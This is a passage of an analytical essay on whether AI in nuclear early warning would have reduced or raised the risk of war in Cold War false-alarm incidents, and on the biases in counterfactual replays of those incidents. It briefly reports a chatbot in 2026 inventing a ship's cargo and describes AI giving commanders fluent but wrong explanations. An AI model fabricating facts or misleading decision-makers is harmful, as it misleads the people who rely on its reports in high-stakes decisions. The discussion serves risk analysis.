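### Luck or working safeguards?

How much danger an AI could have removed depends on why none of these incidents led to war. Some scholars attribute this largely to luck. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, and wants researchers to take luck seriously. Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, finds a "survivability bias" in existing research and stresses how little anyone can know about such catastrophes or control them. Lebow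 (2023), in *Facing Nuclear War*, uses counterfactual analysis of the Cuban missile crisis to conclude that unintended escalation was more likely than people generally assume. Counterfactual analysis and replays are related methods, so that conclusion is open to some of the same biases.

Others think the safeguards worked. Hart and Goldwater thought that the system as a whole had done its job in June 1980. According to Time, Brown assured Carter that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer information. Tertrais credits the people in charge of the weapons, who with rare exceptions were responsible and careful. If independent sensors prevented war, AI that read the same sensors could have done part of the officers' job, but replacing the officers would have been riskier if it was their caution that prevented war.

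Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, was less confident. After the November 1979 alarm, he complained of "a complacency about handling [such alarms] that disturbs me", as quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists.

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tested two theories of dangerous technology against American nuclear history. One holds that organisations can run hazardous systems safely with enough backups, training and discipline. The other holds that complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly will eventually fail in ways nobody planned for. The lack of an accidental war fits the first theory, but Sagan found many dangerous incidents in the archives and concluded that the safeguards often did not explain why these ended well. Individual common sense and luck helped, as did the prudence of Soviet fighter pilots, whom no American safeguard controlled.

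It helps to ask what would have happened if the same fault had occurred during a severe crisis. Bruce Blair found that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence warning of attack. This finding appears in the technical supplement to a study of accidental war, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks"*. In a severe crisis, intelligence would already have pointed to war, so one false satellite or radar report could have been enough. NORAD also feared sabotage and jamming so much that, in a crisis, it was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

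American forces spent 30 days on raised alert in October and November 1962. At the rates of 1979 and 1980, duty officers would have held about eight conferences on possible threats in that time, with a 20% chance that at least one possible threat would have been serious enough for a threat assessment conference. Luck can therefore mean that the chip happened to fail in a calm month.

Blair's finding also suggests a danger that replays of calm incidents would miss. If NORAD had counted an AI's judgement as one of the two sources it needed for a high-confidence warning, an AI reading a false satellite signal would have turned that one signal into such a warning, even with no crisis.

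The side researchers take in the dispute about luck can determine a replay's result before it starts. Suppose an AI would remove 90% of the existing risk of war in an incident but add a 0.1% risk through its own faults.

| Chance of war without the AI | Chance of war with the AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | Five times safer |
| 0.01% | 0.101% | Ten times more dangerous |

The AI is the same in both rows. A writer who thinks the world was lucky will start near the first row and find that AI helps, while one who trusts the safeguards will start near the second and find that AI does harm.

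### An AI made to fit the argument

Authors have even more freedom in describing the machine than in describing the history. Tegmark writes that if Petrov "had been a computer, he would have followed proper protocol", and that some analysts think a nuclear war might have started. In 2015 that was a reasonable description of most military software. But defining a computer as something that follows protocol decides in advance how it will act in the replay, just as making Berkoff's adviser impartial guaranteed that it would correct Kennedy's biases. Tegmark's general conclusion is only that nobody can be confident that AI won't raise the risk.

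A simple check is to swap the machines between incidents. Berkoff's impartial adviser, placed in Petrov's bunker, would probably rate the alarm as doubtful. Tegmark's protocol-following computer would probably recommend the air strike that doctrine favoured if it were in the White House in 1962. If the verdict changes with the machine but not with the incident, the replay has mostly tested the author's idea of AI. Stating the machine's role, training and error rates in advance makes this easier to spot, but it doesn't show which specification is realistic.

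Tegmark's concern about inhibitions depends less on how good the machine is. A president who had to kill a friend to get the launch codes would hesitate more than one who only had to press a button, and one who delegated the decision to a machine might hesitate least of all. Replays tend to leave this out because they concentrate on how the AI assesses the alarm rather than how its presence makes the leader feel.

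A subtler bias comes from removing old errors without adding new ones. The record shows how the moon, the clouds and the chip misled people, so an author can give the AI a fix for each. It has no evidence of how an AI would have failed in the same bunker, because none was there. Yet safeguards can introduce faults, as NORAD's software test did in 1979 and its line checks did in 1980. An AI can also make errors that no Cold War radar could have made, as a chatbot did in 2026 when it invented a cargo for a Chinese ship.

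The errors an AI adds can outweigh the ones it removes, even if they are rarer. Suppose that a warning system produces four serious false alarms over some period and that commanders would act on one in 100 of them, an expected 0.04 mistaken responses. An AI removes 90% of these alarms but adds one of its own, with a fluent explanation that commanders would act on one time in ten. False alarms fall from 4 to 1.4, but expected mistaken responses more than double, to 0.4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.1, or 0.104.

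Replays also usually hold forces, doctrine and the opponent's behaviour fixed. That keeps the incident recognisable, but governments would have reorganised their forces around a warning system they trusted. With earlier and more reliable warnings from AI, for example, Soviet leaders might have adopted launch on warning after all. If false alarms became ten times rarer but leaders became 20 times as likely to launch on each one, the risk of a mistaken launch would double. The opponent would have adapted too, perhaps by hiding its missiles better or learning how to fool the software.

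A replay that starts at the near-miss leaves out what AI would have changed beforehand. Sometimes this hides a benefit. If the replay starts with the Soviet submarine B-59 already surrounded, it ignores the chance that AI would have detected the missiles in Cuba early enough to prevent the crisis. More often it hides a harm, because the replay introduces AI suddenly, before anyone has come to depend on it.

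Finally, replays tend to stop when the alarm ends, so they miss its later effects. *What Luck Has to Do With It* examines Petrov's alarm and Able Archer and finds that experiences of nuclear luck can make decision-makers more careful. False alarms can also lead to repairs. After the one in November 1979, the approvals for NORAD's separate test centre took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, according to Hart and Goldwater. If an AI had quietly removed the false attack from the screens, it would have prevented six minutes of alarm, but the test computer might have stayed connected to the live system.

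These biases do not all point the same way, so they cannot simply be subtracted from a verdict.

| Source of bias | Usual effect on the verdict | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring people by results and AI by risk | Against AI | Error rates for both, from all alarms |
| Listing mainly machine errors that people caught | Against AI | Adding human errors that machines caught |
| Mostly American cases | Makes AI look less important | More disclosure by other countries |
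| Conflicting memoirs | Either way | A separate replay for each version |
| Hindsight | For AI if it gets the hero's insight; against it if peace seems inevitable | An author who does not know the outcome |
| Exaggerated danger and lone heroes | Exaggerates the AI's effect; often against replacing people | Including the later checks |
| Choosing a wise or a rigid AI | For a wise one, against a rigid one | Running both |
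| No new kinds of error | For AI | Adding plausible AI failures |
| Fixed forces, doctrine and opponents | Usually for AI | A second replay in which they adapt |
| Stopping when the alarm ends | For AI that hides faults | Counting what people learned |

### What replays are good for

Replays are a poor way to estimate the overall risk of nuclear war, with or without AI. A better starting point is *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), which bases its model on the rate of all American false alarms between 1977 and 1983 instead of a few famous ones. The model is a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to occur together to cause a disaster. A false alarm has to arise, officers have to take it seriously enough to involve the country's leaders, and the leaders have to launch before anyone finds the error. The model calculates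 these steps separately for calm periods and crises.

The last step shows how little the record can tell us. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues found one case in which leaders had faced a sufficiently serious false alarm, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. For crises they found none. With no cases, their model treats every probability of a launch from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, which gives an average of 50%. In general, after *n* cases in which leaders held back, the average is

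1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

One case lowers the estimate to 33%, but lowering it to 1% would take 98 cases. These averages mostly reflect missing data, so they are weak evidence about the leaders themselves. There are no cases of leaders advised by an AI, even from calm periods.

A handful of cases can reveal ways for things to go wrong. Bennett compares nuclear close calls with incidents in aviation and anaesthesia, where investigators have made disasters much rarer by studying near misses. Nuclear incidents are far fewer and more secret, so Bennett does not expect them to yield precise probabilities. They can still show which paths to nuclear use deserve attention, and one well-documented case is enough to prove that a path exists. For example, the chip failure of June 1980 showed that a test message should not look like an attack, and that lesson holds however often chips fail.

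In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay similarly recommends using AI simulations to explore how a crisis might escalate, not to predict whether it will. Keay ran language-model simulations of future conflicts, including an American war with China over Taiwan in 2030, hundreds of times under varying conditions. Nuclear use tended to begin when one side was about to lose the conventional war in a region, well before its national survival was in doubt. Planners could examine that path more closely. But all the runs share the assumptions of the model and the material it was given, so they are not equivalent to evidence from hundreds of real crises.

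Replays are most useful for testing a particular design. Engineers could feed a proposed warning system the changing numbers of June 1980 and see whether it flagged the disagreement between command posts. They could give it the November 1979 scenario and see whether it checked which sensors had detected the missiles. Any such test should also cover a harder problem. Hart and Goldwater questioned whether officers who had just identified a false alarm would recognise a real attack that followed it. An AI that had learned to dismiss the first set of missiles might also dismiss the second, and replaying the seven incidents would not reveal this because none was followed by an attack.

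Such tests are better at finding flaws than at showing that a system is reliable. A design that fails one of the seven incidents has a flaw that its engineers should fix before anyone relies on the system. But a system that got 5% of such cases wrong would still pass all seven about 70% of the time, even if its engineers had never heard of the incidents.
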